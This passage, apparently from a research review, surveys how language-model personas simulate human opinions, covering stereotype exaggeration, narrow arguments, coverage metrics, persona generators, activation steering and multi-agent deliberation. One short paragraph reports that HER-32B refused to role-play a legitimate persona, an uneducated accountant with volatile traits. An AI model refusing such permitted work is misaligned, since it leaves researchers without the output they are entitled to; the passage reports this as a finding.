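A model that writes a persona to match an opinion is judging other people, which is a different task from answering as a persona. Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tested both tasks with four inkblots and eight pieces of abstract art, which have no agreed meaning.

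Three hundred people each looked at four of the images and gave three objects, three concepts and a feeling for each one. Other participants predicted what Republicans and Democrats would say. Separate surveys covered men and women, introverts and extroverts, city and country people, and morning and night people. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 11B also did both tasks. For the first, they gave their own associations after a prompt such as "You are a Republican".

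The researchers then asked a model which group each list of words came from. Random guessing would be right half the time. These are the results for the political parties, with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

| Source of the words | Own associations | Predictions about partisans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 49.3% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.5% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 64.0% | 79.3% |

GPT-4o mini's predictions were still the easiest to sort when Llama was the judge (83.8% correct, against 57.4% for people's), which suggests that the result is not only due to GPT-4o mini recognising its own stereotypes. For the other pairs of groups, GPT-4o mini sorted its own predictions correctly 85% to 99.9% of the time.

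Zhao and colleagues conclude that people exaggerate real tendencies while models "hallucinate" differences that do not exist. The figures are better evidence that people and models differ in degree than that they differ in kind. For the political parties, the judge did no better than chance when given people's own associations, so it found no real tendency for people's predictions to exaggerate. The judge may also have missed real differences, because a model that has learned only stereotypes can't recognise a partisan difference that doesn't fit them. The prediction surveys falsely told participants that research had found differences between the groups, and the models received the same instructions. Both sets of predictions therefore probably show larger differences than a neutral question would produce.

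When GPT-4o mini was given a person's associations for three images and predicted those for the fourth, its predictions varied more than with a group label but still less than people's. Both models are small and date from 2024, and inkblots are an extreme case. Supporters of different parties do disagree about cars, so a model writing personas for the car ban has some real differences to draw on.

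The exaggeration also depends on what the persona contains. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026), simulated partisans with full personas had a wider gap in feelings towards the two parties than real Americans did. All the simulated Democrats called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and the simulated Republicans said the same of Democrats. Removing one marker of partisan feeling from the personas reduced the gap to the level in a national survey, and removing more made it too small.

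DeepBind, another method of giving a model a persona, came closer to people's behaviour in games with money. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) reports a partisan gap of 1.76 among real Republicans in a game about trust, and 2.00 among the closest simulated Republicans.

When a study is about stereotypes, a model has to reproduce what people believe about a group, whether or not it is true. *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* (Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, ICML 2026) compared how 193 people and five open models rated 50 intersectional groups. The models rated marginalised groups, such as Black, gay and transgender women, more negatively than people did, and White, heterosexual, cisgender men more positively. Audits of generated profiles have mostly found flattering language about minorities, so models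 may describe a group warmly in profiles and still rate it unfavourably.

The average Wasserstein distance between the models' ratings and people's was 1.5 to 2 times a baseline calculated from the human ratings alone. Khan and colleagues also used a ratio to compare how closely a model matches people's ratings across subgroups. They set four-fifths as the threshold for comparable treatment, and all five models fell below it for disability, race, nationality, language and socio-economic status. A researcher who used these models to study prejudice would therefore get worse data about some groups than others.

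### Model essays and public debates

Newer and larger models still produce a narrow range of arguments. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,039 essays from 195 *New York Times* debates, in which invited writers answered the same question, and 448 longer essays from 61 *Boston Review* forums. Models from five companies wrote essays on the same questions. Another model extracted each essay's main argument and labelled which arguments substantially overlapped. Its labels matched those of each of two human annotators on 93% of a sample of pairs.

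An argument counts as unique if it overlaps with no other in its group. Larger groups naturally contain more overlaps, so Kim and colleagues compared samples of equal size. If a group has $n$ arguments and one of them overlaps with $d$ others, the chance that a sample of $m$ arguments containing it includes none of those others is

$$\binom{n-1-d}{m-1}\Big/\binom{n-1}{m-1}.$$

The share of unique arguments is the average of this chance over the whole group. For example, suppose nine people write about the car ban and Frank's argument overlaps with those of two others. If a sample of five includes Frank, the chance that it includes neither of those two people is $\binom{6}{4}/\binom{8}{4} = 15/70$, or about 21%.

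In the newspaper debates, 65.3% of people's main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models' when the prompt contained only the question. The study's design widens this gap in two ways. The researchers reduced each model's essays on a question to one representative argument, which removed any variety within a model. The human writers were also invited guests, and editors usually choose debaters who disagree, so they probably repeated one another less than randomly chosen people would.

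The researchers then had each model write a set of essays in one reply and make them as different as possible, which is close to opinion-first generation. This made the arguments much more varied, but a typical model still covered only about half of the distinct human arguments. Gemini had the highest share of unique arguments, at 82%, well above the human figure, but covered only 55% of the human arguments, so high variety doesn't guarantee good coverage. Of Claude's arguments, 58% were unique, and they covered 50% of the human ones.

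One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. Given only the question, all five models argued for keeping basic hygiene and giving up the pursuit of total sterility. When prompted for variety, four of the five also argued for better education about washing hands, as one of the human writers had. Only one made another writer's argument that religious purification is a search for the sacred. One model added that sterility gets in the way of human connection, which none of the nine human writers had mentioned.

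Across the newspaper debates, 40% to 52% of the varied arguments from each model had no human counterpart. Some may be arguments that nobody would make, but each debate had only about five writers, so others may be arguments that another writer would have made. A second group of writers, like the one Yang and colleagues used, would help to distinguish the two kinds.

Combining all five models raised coverage to 73.9%. Together they recovered 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those that one person had made. A company looking for unusual complaints about its product would care most about the nearly one third of single-person arguments that the models missed.

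The most direct evidence about matched personas comes from a version of the experiment in which each prompt described one of the human writers. The prompt gave the writer's main argument, an anonymised biography and the tone of the essay, and the model supplied the supporting reasons. The researchers compared essays that shared a main argument, so only the reasons could differ. Among the human writers, 41.0% of supporting reasons were unique, compared with an average of 18.4% when one model wrote as each of these people in turn.

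A builder could therefore write 25 different personas opposing the car ban and still get much the same argument from each. This result comes from only 16 debates, but the examples suggest that the models' arguments are less specific than people's. People more often named a particular case or remedy, such as bicycle lanes separated from traffic by a barrier, while the models more often cited unnamed research or called for broad reforms.

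Training might reinforce the problem. Kim and colleagues gave pairs of essays to six automatic evaluators, some of which had learned from human preferences. When both essays were by people, the evaluators preferred the one with a common argument in 59% to 75% of debates, though the 59% could be due to chance. This fits the idea that raters reward familiar text, which would lead training to favour common arguments. But the experiment can't rule out that common arguments are also better.

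### Asking people whether an answer represents them

People may feel that a generated answer misses their point even if it mentions their argument. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, therefore asked 1,208 Americans to judge models' answers. Each participant wrote their own view on three of 60 contested questions and rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented it. Participants also voted on statements by others, and the researchers used the votes to sort participants into groups with distinct views.

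A view counts as represented if the people who hold it give the answer an average rating of at least 4. An answer's coverage is the share of views it represents, and a weighted version weights each view by the number of people who hold it.

On gun control, participants held six distinct views. The answer from OpenAI's o4-mini represented two of them: support for stricter laws (about 61% of participants) and a mixed position (about 5%). Its coverage was therefore 0.33, or 0.66 when each view is weighted by its share of participants. None of the other seven models represented any of the six views.

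The table gives the averages over all 60 questions, adjusted for differences between questions where the scores are for the eight models.

| | Unweighted | Weighted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| An answer that represents one view (the largest, when weighted) | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Every view that any of the eight models represented | 0.69 | 0.77 |

Of the eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, seven had a lower weighted score than an answer that satisfied only the largest group. The exception was DeepSeek V3, at 0.53. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tested three newer models on the 15 most political questions, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict the ratings. GPT-5.1 and Grok-4 scored 0.33 and 0.35, slightly below o4-mini's 0.36, and Gemini 3 Pro scored the lowest of all, at 0.19.

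Counting the viewpoints in an answer can make it look much more representative than the people who hold those views would judge it to be. An answer about the car ban could dismiss lost trade in half a sentence, and the count would include Frank's view although Frank would not feel represented. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) found a similar gap in medical decisions. With values weighted by their importance to doctors, the models scored 0.85 for mentioning the relevant values but 0.62 for emphasising them.

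*PERSPECTRA* (2026) reports that models also tend to overestimate the number of distinct viewpoints in a set of arguments. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) used Poole-Dayan and colleagues' questions but told the automatic judge to check whether the answer included a perspective instead of whether a user would feel represented. Scores from the two versions therefore measure different things, even though both use the same benchmark.

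About 60 people answered each question, and the researchers sometimes sorted them into more than 15 groups, so a few people's ratings could decide whether a view counted as represented. The groups seem to reflect real disagreement, since participants approved of 85% of statements from their own group and 49% of those from others. But the researchers formed the groups from those same votes, so some of this difference was bound to appear.

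A person might also give an answer a low rating because it represents other people too. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) objects that the benchmark's score always rises as an answer includes more perspectives, while adding one group's view can lower another group's approval. The human ratings could reflect some of this lost approval, though. If a long passage about parking annoyed supporters of the car ban, their average rating might drop below 4, and the score would fall.

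An assistant that adapts to its user may present fewer views. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compared models' answers with claims from online discussions and found that the answers covered a narrower range after the user revealed a belief. Someone who tells an assistant that they oppose the car ban may hear less about why others support it.

None of this tests whether a matched persona resembles the people who hold its view. A builder could adapt the benchmark by showing Frank's profile and reasons to real opponents of the ban and asking how well he represents them. It would also be worth testing within groups such as shopkeepers, because an answer could cover the range of views in the whole population and still leave out the disagreements among shopkeepers. Wu and Bodhwani found only four eligible studies of whether models cover the range of human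 views, and all four treated the population as a whole.

### Speaking for others

Wang and colleagues object to replacing people with models partly because people have a history of speaking for groups they don't belong to. Many autistic people want accommodations and less stigma, but carers and relatives speaking on their behalf have often asked for medical treatment instead. Researchers have also blindfolded sighted people to study blindness, although wearing a blindfold for a few minutes is very different from living without sight. Using a model to answer as a blind person can continue this practice, especially if its answers resemble those of sighted people.

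Part of the objection would remain even if the answers were accurate. People who take part in a study can raise something the researchers had not thought of, refuse to answer, and have some influence over what others say about them. They can do none of this when a model predicts their answers instead. Wang and colleagues also quote the legal scholar Geddes, who warns that when prediction is easy, letting people decide for themselves "will feel increasingly costly".

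One reason to use models is that studies with people take time and money and can tire or upset participants. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) points out that a model can produce many answers at almost no extra cost. In an experiment on how people judge the accuracy of news headlines, some models reproduced the direction of the effects, but others distorted their size. That may be good enough for a pilot study, which is meant to show whether the full study is worth running.

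Wang and colleagues accept some of these uses. They consider it more justifiable to supplement people with models than to replace them, and allow for studies that would otherwise be too expensive or would expose participants to distressing material. They find replacing people hardest to justify when only members of a group can answer the question, such as what it is like to be non-binary, and easier to justify when the task is to label a large dataset or think of unusual ways to use a product.

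Sparing people distress can conflict with the need for first-hand knowledge. Labelling abusive messages is unpleasant, and a model can do some of that work without its output being passed off as anyone's experience. A survey of people who have suffered abuse may also distress them, but only they can answer it, so using a model instead would mean making up their answers.

The argument from cost also depends on what would happen without the model. A generated list of objections might improve the plans of a small charity that could never afford a survey. But if a city council could afford one and uses personas because they are cheaper, residents lose a chance to be heard. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* recommends using models for role-play and quick tests of hypotheses, provided that researchers check the output against human data. Because someone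 still has to ask people, this condition limits the savings.

Organisers of a public meeting can avoid some of the problem by presenting an argument without a persona. But the council has to ask disabled residents before saying that they would accept the car ban with an exemption.

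## Measurements of whole populations and attempts to widen them

A builder could read fifty shopkeeper personas one at a time and find each believable, but the population would be useless if all fifty were Frank under different names. A test that checks only whether each answer suits its persona would miss the same fault. For example, it would pass fifty opponents of the car ban who all rate it 20 out of 100. Finding the fault requires comparing the whole set of answers with those of a real population.

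Kumagae and Kaneko made such a comparison with one score, the distance from real people to their nearest generated neighbours. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used three measures, because a population can be too narrow, too clumped or too simple, and one score would not distinguish these faults.

### Coverage, clustering and dimensionality

Suppose ten residents give the car ban ratings of 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95, on a scale from 0 to 100. A model produces ten personas with ratings of 28, 29, 30, 31, 32, 68, 69, 70, 71 and 72.

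Measuring coverage with numerical answers requires a rule for how close a persona must be to count. Xiao and colleagues give each real person a neighbourhood that extends to their $k$-th nearest real neighbour. Coverage is the share of these neighbourhoods that contain at least one persona. With $k = 1$, each resident's neighbourhood extends 10 points in both directions. The personas near 30 are in the neighbourhoods of the residents at 25 and 35, and those near 70 are in the neighbourhoods of the residents at 65 and 75. The other six residents have no persona in their neighbourhoods, so coverage is 40%.

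The second measure is the Hopkins statistic, which detects clustering. Let $u$ be the average distance from a random position in the personas' range to the nearest persona, and $w$ the average distance from one persona to the next nearest. Then

$$H = \frac{u}{u+w}.$$

In the example $w$ is 1, but $u$ is about 7.4, because the empty gap between 32 and 68 takes up most of the range. That gives $H = 0.88$. Randomly scattered points score about 0.5. The ten residents would score 0.2, because they are more evenly spaced than random points.

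Dimensionality matters once there is a second question. Suppose the personas also rate a tax to pay for buses, and each gives the tax the same rating as the ban. Their answers then lie along a line, and the second question adds no information. Dimensionality measures how fast the number of neighbours around a persona grows with distance. Doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours along a line and quadruples it on an evenly filled plane. Personas can have high coverage and still have this fault. In one illustration by Xiao and colleagues, a single line passes through 89% of the human neighbourhoods.

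### Eight models and 2,058 people

The researchers built their personas by combining 26 attributes, including age, country, politics, hobbies and medical history. They did not match the personas to census data because they wanted to see whether models could handle unusual people. After removing impossible combinations, such as a five-year-old accountant, they had 1,144 personas. Models answered the Big Five Inventory, a questionnaire with 44 statements about extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness, as each persona. The researchers compared these answers with those of 2,058 Americans.

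In the table, fidelity is the rank correlation between the level of a trait in the persona's description and its score on the questionnaire. The gap is the difference between personas with high and low levels of a trait, in standard deviations. The last four models had extra training for role-play.

| | Coverage | Clustering | Dimensionality | Fidelity | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
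| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 | 0.92 | 7.7 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 0.92 | 9.6 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 0.93 | 11.0 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

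Seven of the eight models clustered more than people did. Qwen3-4B reached 80% of the human neighbourhoods, but its answers had only half the human dimensionality. MiniMax-M2-Her would look like the best model on variety alone, since its personas were neither clumped nor simple, but they were far from the real people.

Xiao and colleagues drew samples of 50 to 1,100 and found that adding personas barely helped. As samples grew, coverage rose quickly for people but slowly for the models, which stayed far below. Generating many more personas from the same model therefore can't fix a population that is too narrow.

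Some of the clustering may come from the prompts. Each persona had a low, neutral or high level of each of five traits, which allows only 243 combinations, while real people can fall anywhere in between. A model that gave similar answers for every persona with the same five levels would produce clumps even if it portrayed each level accurately. The prompts can't be the whole explanation, because CoSER-Llama-8B gave the middle answer to 84% of the statements. This model is Llama 3.1 8B trained further on characters from literature, which cut its coverage from 0.47 to 0.16. Similar training narrowed the population that Qwen3-32B produced.

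Most of these models are small, and none is a general-purpose model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. But greater size alone doesn't seem to fix the problem, since Qwen3-32B covered less than Qwen3-4B and had a much larger gap between high and low personas.

*Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) compares two ways of predicting how a population would react to an event. In one, separate characters each make a choice and the program adds up the choices. In the other, a model gives the whole population's distribution of choices in a single call. The separate characters' choices were heavily concentrated on one option in 85% of cases. The problem was worst when one option looked like the sensible choice, but it also appeared in matters of taste such as food. A builder who only needs the totals may do better to ask the model for them directly, although this provides no individual characters.

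### Faithful personas and exaggerated traits

The models that followed the assigned traits most closely also exaggerated them. Qwen3-32B's gap of 13.7 is roughly the gap there would be if extraverts averaged 4.7 on a five-point scale, introverts averaged 1.3, and nearly everyone scored within half a point of their group's average. If the two groups were the same size, the difference between them would account for 98% of the variance in scores.

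Xiao and colleagues compare these gaps with the 0.1 to 0.5 that psychologists usually find between groups of people. This comparison is too harsh because the psychologists' groups differ in something other than the trait, whereas here the trait itself defines the groups. If a trait follows a bell curve, the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring thirds of people is about 4.1. The five models with fidelity above 0.9 had gaps of 7.7 to 13.7, so they still exaggerated considerably, by a factor of about two or three.

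A persona test that rewards fidelity could therefore lead a builder to choose the model that produces the most polarised population. Choosing the least faithful model would not solve the problem either, as the results for MiniMax-M2-Her show.

The personas also judged 131 moral dilemmas, rating whether the narrator or the other people were in the wrong. Assigned politics explained at most 0.5% of the variance in their answers. Even this overstates its influence, because with four political categories and 1,144 personas, answers unrelated to politics would give an average of $3/1143$, or about 0.3%. Political stereotyping therefore does not explain why the answers were so narrow.

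This differs greatly from Chen and colleagues' finding that political leaning explained 60% to 69% of the variation in some models' answers about gender roles. The tasks may account for much of the difference. Many personal quarrels have little to do with politics, and the dilemma prompt's instruction to judge as an impartial third person may have led the model to set the persona aside. Nobody knows how much politics should have affected the judgments, because there were no human answers to compare them with.

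A model could be narrow on one task and varied on the other. Xiao and colleagues measured the effective number of answer options, which is one divided by the collision probability and can't exceed 5. CoSER-Llama-8B used 1.4 options on the personality questionnaire and 4.3 on the dilemmas. Qwen3-4B, which had the best coverage of personality, used only 1.2 on the dilemmas, and all its personas gave the same answer to 17 of them.

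A model's writing can vary widely even when its personas differ little from one another. When each persona wrote three introductions of itself, differences between texts by the same persona accounted for 83% of the variation in MiniMax-M2-Her's style. A keyword search, which misses indirect hints, found that across the eight models 89% of introductions mentioned the persona's gender and 86% the country, but only 30% mentioned age and 23% social class. A set of these introductions would therefore look mixed by nationality but give little information about class.

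HER-32B sometimes refused to play a persona. It rejected an accountant with no education, high neuroticism and low agreeableness, partly on the grounds that someone so volatile might not have a stable accounting career. The researchers had kept such personas in the set because some real people have these combinations of traits.

Adding more attributes may not help. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that as personas gain attributes, their representations inside the model move closer together. This is compatible with Yao's finding that life stories produced more varied opinions than bare occupations, because texts can vary in subject matter even when the model represents the people behind them similarly.

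### Evolving a generator of personas

Census data is the usual starting point for a varied population. The chip company NVIDIA publishes large sets of personas made this way. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas* (2025) introduced the first set, which draws on the US census and on research into names and personality traits. The collection now has about 53 million personas from seven countries, according to NVIDIA's *Designing Nemotron-Personas*. NVIDIA's *Nemotron Personas Dataset for locale* (2026) describes a recent Korean edition that combines a statistical model with the language model Gemma 4. Jang and colleagues tested 640 Korean personas from this collection, and the personas' answers were still wrong by 31 points on average.

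Paglieri and colleagues tried to spread personas out deliberately. Their program, Persona Generator, takes a description of a setting, such as "clients of food delivery apps in London", and a few axes on which people there might differ. A language model first writes short descriptions in sequence, placing each person on the axes, and then expands them in parallel into full personas. The first stage determines the variety of the population, and the second mostly saves time.

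The researchers did not write the final program by hand. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites code and an automatic test decides which versions to keep. Each round went as follows:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed the generator's code, following a suggestion such as requesting people at the extreme ends of each axis or people with internal contradictions.
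2. The new generator wrote 25 personas for each questionnaire in a batch.
3. Gemma 3 27B answered the questions as each persona, after considering what kind of situation it was in, what kind of person it was and what such a person would do.
4. The system scored how widely the answers were spread and kept the versions that did best on each of six measures.

| Measure | What it rewards |
| --- | --- |
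| Coverage | Having a persona near as many random positions as possible |
| Convex hull volume | Personas that together enclose a large region |
| Average distance | Pairs of personas that are far apart |
| Minimum distance | No two personas that are nearly the same |
| Dispersion | No large empty regions |
| KL divergence | Closeness to an even spread over the whole space |

A set of personas could easily score well on any one of these measures without being well spread out. A few extreme personas can enclose a large region and leave the middle empty, and two clusters at opposite ends have a high average distance between personas.

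The search ran for 500 rounds and took about three days and 25 million calls to Gemma, but the resulting program took little compute to run. Gemini had written the 50 questionnaires, on subjects ranging from courtiers in Japan in the year 1000 to job losses from AI in 2035. On the ten held back for testing, the best generator covered 82% of the possible positions and Nemotron personas covered 73%. A diversity prompt, which Claude Opus 4.6 produced by revising the starting program to make its personas as varied as possible, covered 65%.

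Those scores concern possible answers rather than real people's answers, so the researchers had 100 personas from each method take the Big Five Inventory and compared their results with those of 1,000 people.

| Method | Coverage of human answers | Personas within the human range | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persona Generator | 62.9% | 98% | 0.99 |
| Diversity prompt | 54.1% | 100% | 2.16 |
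| Nemotron personas | 51.5% | 100% | 3.00 |
| Invented childhood memories | 44.0% | 100% | 3.73 |
| Name only | 28.1% | 100% | 5.03 |

The generator had the widest coverage and matched the human distribution most closely, with very few personas outside the human range. Grounding personas in demographics did not ensure a realistic spread of personalities.

The comparison with Nemotron favours the generator, though, because its program had access to the axes used in the test, while NVIDIA wrote its personas for general purposes. The sample personas contain scores on those axes. One, an electrician named Elias, says "My AGI Threat Appraisal is sky-high at 0.91", and then answers a questionnaire about how threatening AI is. Including the scores makes it easy to spread out the answers, but it doesn't show that the model can work out what an electrician who lost his job would think. The diversity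 prompt is a fairer comparison because it started from the same two-stage program. The generator leads it by about 9 percentage points.

The Big Five Inventory was also one of four questionnaires given to Gemini as examples before it wrote the others. The search never used the human answers, but it may have favoured generators that suit this type of questionnaire.

One result for larger populations looks wrong. When the researchers increased the number of personas from 25 to 100, the average distance between Nemotron personas fell from 2.56 to 0.90. The average distance in a random sample shouldn't depend much on the sample's size, and the averages for the other methods changed far less. Until someone explains the drop, the figures for 25 personas are the better guide to how Nemotron compares with the other methods.

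### Coverage before proportions

Paglieri and colleagues aimed for coverage first and left matching the proportions of real populations for later. They argue that their results support this order, because the generator with the best coverage also had the best distributional match. One would expect this when every method starts out too narrow. Coverage and match would stop improving together if a generator spread its personas too widely, and the six measures give higher scores to an even spread, which real populations rarely have.

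Suppose residents rate the car ban on a five-point scale, and most are near the middle.

| Population | Shares of the five ratings | Coverage | Total variation distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real residents | 5%, 20%, 50%, 20%, 5% | – | – |
| Collapsed | 0%, 0%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 20% | 0.50 |
| Somewhat narrow | 0%, 15%, 70%, 15%, 0% | 60% | 0.20 |
| Evenly spread | 20%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 100% | 0.30 |

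The evenly spread population scores better than the collapsed one on both measures. But the somewhat narrow population matches the residents better than the evenly spread one, although it lacks the strongest supporters and opponents. A pollster with no survey to correct the shares would therefore prefer the somewhat narrow population.

If a survey can supply the weights, the evenly spread population is better, because weighting can't create the two missing groups. The Persona Generator's population is also incomplete, since 37% of the human neighbourhoods contained no persona.

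Wide coverage of personality is weak evidence of wide coverage of opinion. Two equally extraverted and agreeable people can disagree about the car ban because one owns a hardware shop. The contrast between CoSER-Llama-8B and Qwen3-4B shows that a model can cover a wide range of one and a narrow range of the other. Most of the questionnaires in the search measured attitudes, but only along two or three axes that Gemini had named in advance. If the axes for the car ban were concern about air quality and concern about trade, Maya and Margaret might have the same scores, and nothing would lead the program to include the exemption for disabled passengers that distinguishes their opinions.

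Opinion-first generation could supply what the axes leave out. A builder could list perspectives, turn the disagreements between them into axes, and have the generator spread personas along those axes. Nobody in these studies tried this, and the personas would still need to be checked against what residents write in their own words.

### Changing the model's internal representations

If a prompt can't keep personas distinct, a researcher with access to the model can intervene in its internal workings. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called hidden states. In *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the hidden states of 500 simulated people were well spread out in the middle layers but bunched together again in the last ones, where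 the model forms its answer.

Their method adds a demographic signal to the hidden states. For each attribute, such as religion, they have the model answer questions in the role of people with each possible value. They average the hidden states for one value and subtract the average over all values, which leaves a vector for what sets that value apart. When the model later answers as a particular person, the method adds that person's vectors together with random noise:

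$$\tilde{h} = h + d + \epsilon,$$

where $h$ is the original hidden state, $d$ the demographic vector and $\epsilon$ the noise, which should make people with the same demographics differ. The method also translates each prompt into one of five languages at random and adds a vector for that language.

The researchers simulated 100 participants in the World Values Survey and compared their answers to 259 questions with those of real participants. The table gives the KL divergence, so lower is better. The rival method, which generates a background story for each person, was the best of seven alternatives.

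| Model | Plain prompt | Background stories | Full method | Full method without noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.40 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.29 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Mistral 24B | 1.02 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.68 |

The full method performed best with all four models, but without the noise it did worse than background stories with three of them. Adding noise can widen a narrow distribution without making the simulated people any less interchangeable.

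The vectors also seem to matter. Removing them raised the divergence to between 0.67 and 0.97, more than removing the noise did. But the noise is added along with the vectors, so this test may have removed both. Wang and colleagues also chose the layer for each attribute that brought the answers closest to the human survey, so part of the improvement may come from fitting the method to that survey. Comparing each simulated participant with their real counterpart would show whether the method changed the right participants' answers.

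### What happens when personas talk

Many simulations let their personas discuss a question, which could make their opinions less diverse. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a yes-or-no position on an ethical dilemma or a news issue, along with some of the relevant facts. With GPT-4.1, the agents' positions became more alike in each of three rounds. In 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model and the setup, the final majority matched the answer the same model gave when asked directly. Chance would give about 50%, so the discussions favoured the model's own answer, but only moderately.

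Persuasion is not the main reason the agents' opinions shift. In experiments by Jang and colleagues, groups of six Korean personas reached similar final opinions on six of seven questions, whether they began united on one side, united on the other or evenly split. As in the nuclear power simulation, preventing the agents from seeing one another's speeches usually made little difference.

Jang and colleagues showed agents in that simulation an argument against their current position and varied its supposed source. When agents were told that they had made the argument themselves earlier, 81% to 93% switched sides. Fewer switched when the argument was attributed to another participant than when no source was given, so agents discounted what others told them. Restating an agent's starting position in a single line stopped much of the drift.

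Simulated agents do not always converge when they discuss a topic. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) analysed 1,980 runs with groups of five agents, using topics and questionnaires from 12 real citizens' assemblies. Before discussion, the average distance between agents without personas was about 6.5, compared with 18.8 between people. Discussion reduced the average distance between people by 1.2 and increased it between agents by 0.3 to 0.4.

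The agents' starting views may explain why these results differ. Wan and colleagues began with agents on opposite sides, so the agents could drift back towards the model's usual answer. Flechtner's agents had no assigned views and probably started near that answer.

Flechtner also tried personas based on real participants, in a pilot with 60 discussions. A program sorted the participants' survey answers into five clusters, and each agent received a description of one cluster's values. This raised the starting distance to 27.7, well above the human level. That may be because every group had one agent from each cluster, whereas five people picked at random would often include two who think alike. During discussion, the agents came to agree more about which considerations mattered, but not about which policies to adopt. People came to agree more about both, and their views on policies moved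 closer than their views on considerations.

Information without any discussion can also change personas' opinions in unrealistic ways. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, created personas of the 526 Americans who took part in a deliberation event in 2019. The personas received the event's balanced briefings but, unlike the real participants, did not talk to one another. On a scale from 0 to 10, the real participants became 0.21 points less hostile to the other party. GPT-5.1's personas became 0.50 points more hostile, while the drop in hostility among those of Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B was five to seven times as large as among the real participants. When articles about pasta, gardening and chess replaced the briefings, the personas of both GPT-5.1 and Gemini became 0.75 points less hostile. A change in a persona's opinion after reading an argument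 is therefore poor evidence that the argument would persuade real people.

Discussion may still be useful for collecting arguments. Jang and colleagues found that agents nearly doubled their number of distinct reasons over three rounds, and most ended up giving reasons for both sides. But specific facts tend to disappear. In the news discussions, GPT-4.1 agents lost 68% of the important facts after three rounds of discussion, compared with 19% after three rounds of writing without interacting. A builder who uses discussion to find objections to the car ban should save every round, since Margaret's hospital appointments might come up in the first round and be reduced to "accessibility concerns" by the last.

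## Trials with real people and effects on assistants

A council that collects objections to the car ban from personas needs the people who read the objections to notice something they had missed, whether or not the personas behave like residents. A few trials have given generated perspectives to real people and recorded how they responded.

### Absent stakeholders at a student assembly

After watching students at an earlier assembly struggle to role-play absent people, Suyash Fulay and Deb Roy of MIT built the tool in *The Empty Chair*, which uses GPT-4o to write those people's views instead. They tested it at a three-day assembly where 19 undergraduates discussed how their university should meet its climate commitments. The delegates were volunteers who already cared about sustainability, and they included no staff, so many views were likely missing.

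In a one-hour session, the delegates split into four groups to draft questions for a panel of experts. The tool transcribed the first half hour of discussion and then worked in three steps:

1. GPT-4o used the transcript to write profiles of three people whose perspectives were missing. Each profile included the person's job, income, politics, life story and interest in sustainability. At least one of the three had to have little interest in it.
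2. The group read the profiles and picked a person. The tool showed what that person disagreed with and found missing from the discussion. The prompt told GPT-4o not to be too polite.
3. The facilitator could also generate a question for the panel from that person's point of view.

This is mostly persona-first generation, although the model chose each person because a view seemed missing. It often chose the owner of a small local business, much like Frank, or one of the university's maintenance workers.

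Delegates rated the tool 6.16 on average for prompting discussion of missing perspectives and 5.61 for usefulness, apparently on a seven-point scale. One described the output as "blind spots on demand". Delegates rated the generated questions lower, at 5.42, and some found them too general, possibly because the prompt told GPT-4o to keep them "relatively general".

The groups left out most of the generated questions, but two that they recommended were close variants of ones from small-business personas. This is better evidence of an effect than the ratings, although students might have thought of local businesses anyway. Delegates also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them about sustainability, but they had spent the day in other discussions and there was no control group.

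One delegate worried that assemblies might use the tool as a poor substitute for inviting a wider range of people, and suggested presenting the missing points without personas. Others liked the life stories because they made a concern feel like a real person's problem. Every group saw personas, so the trial can't settle this disagreement. Fulay and Roy acknowledge that they did not ask any business owners or staff whether the personas represented them.

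### Recorded voices

No second trial of the tool seems to have appeared, but Fulay and Roy later worked on a related tool that uses real people's words. In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) had an AI interviewer talk to 90 Americans about the minimum wage and about whether companies should favour domestic applicants. A student using Agora drafts a policy, and GPT-4.1 predicts how much each interviewee would support it. The student can then click on an interviewee to hear a short recording of that person's reasons.

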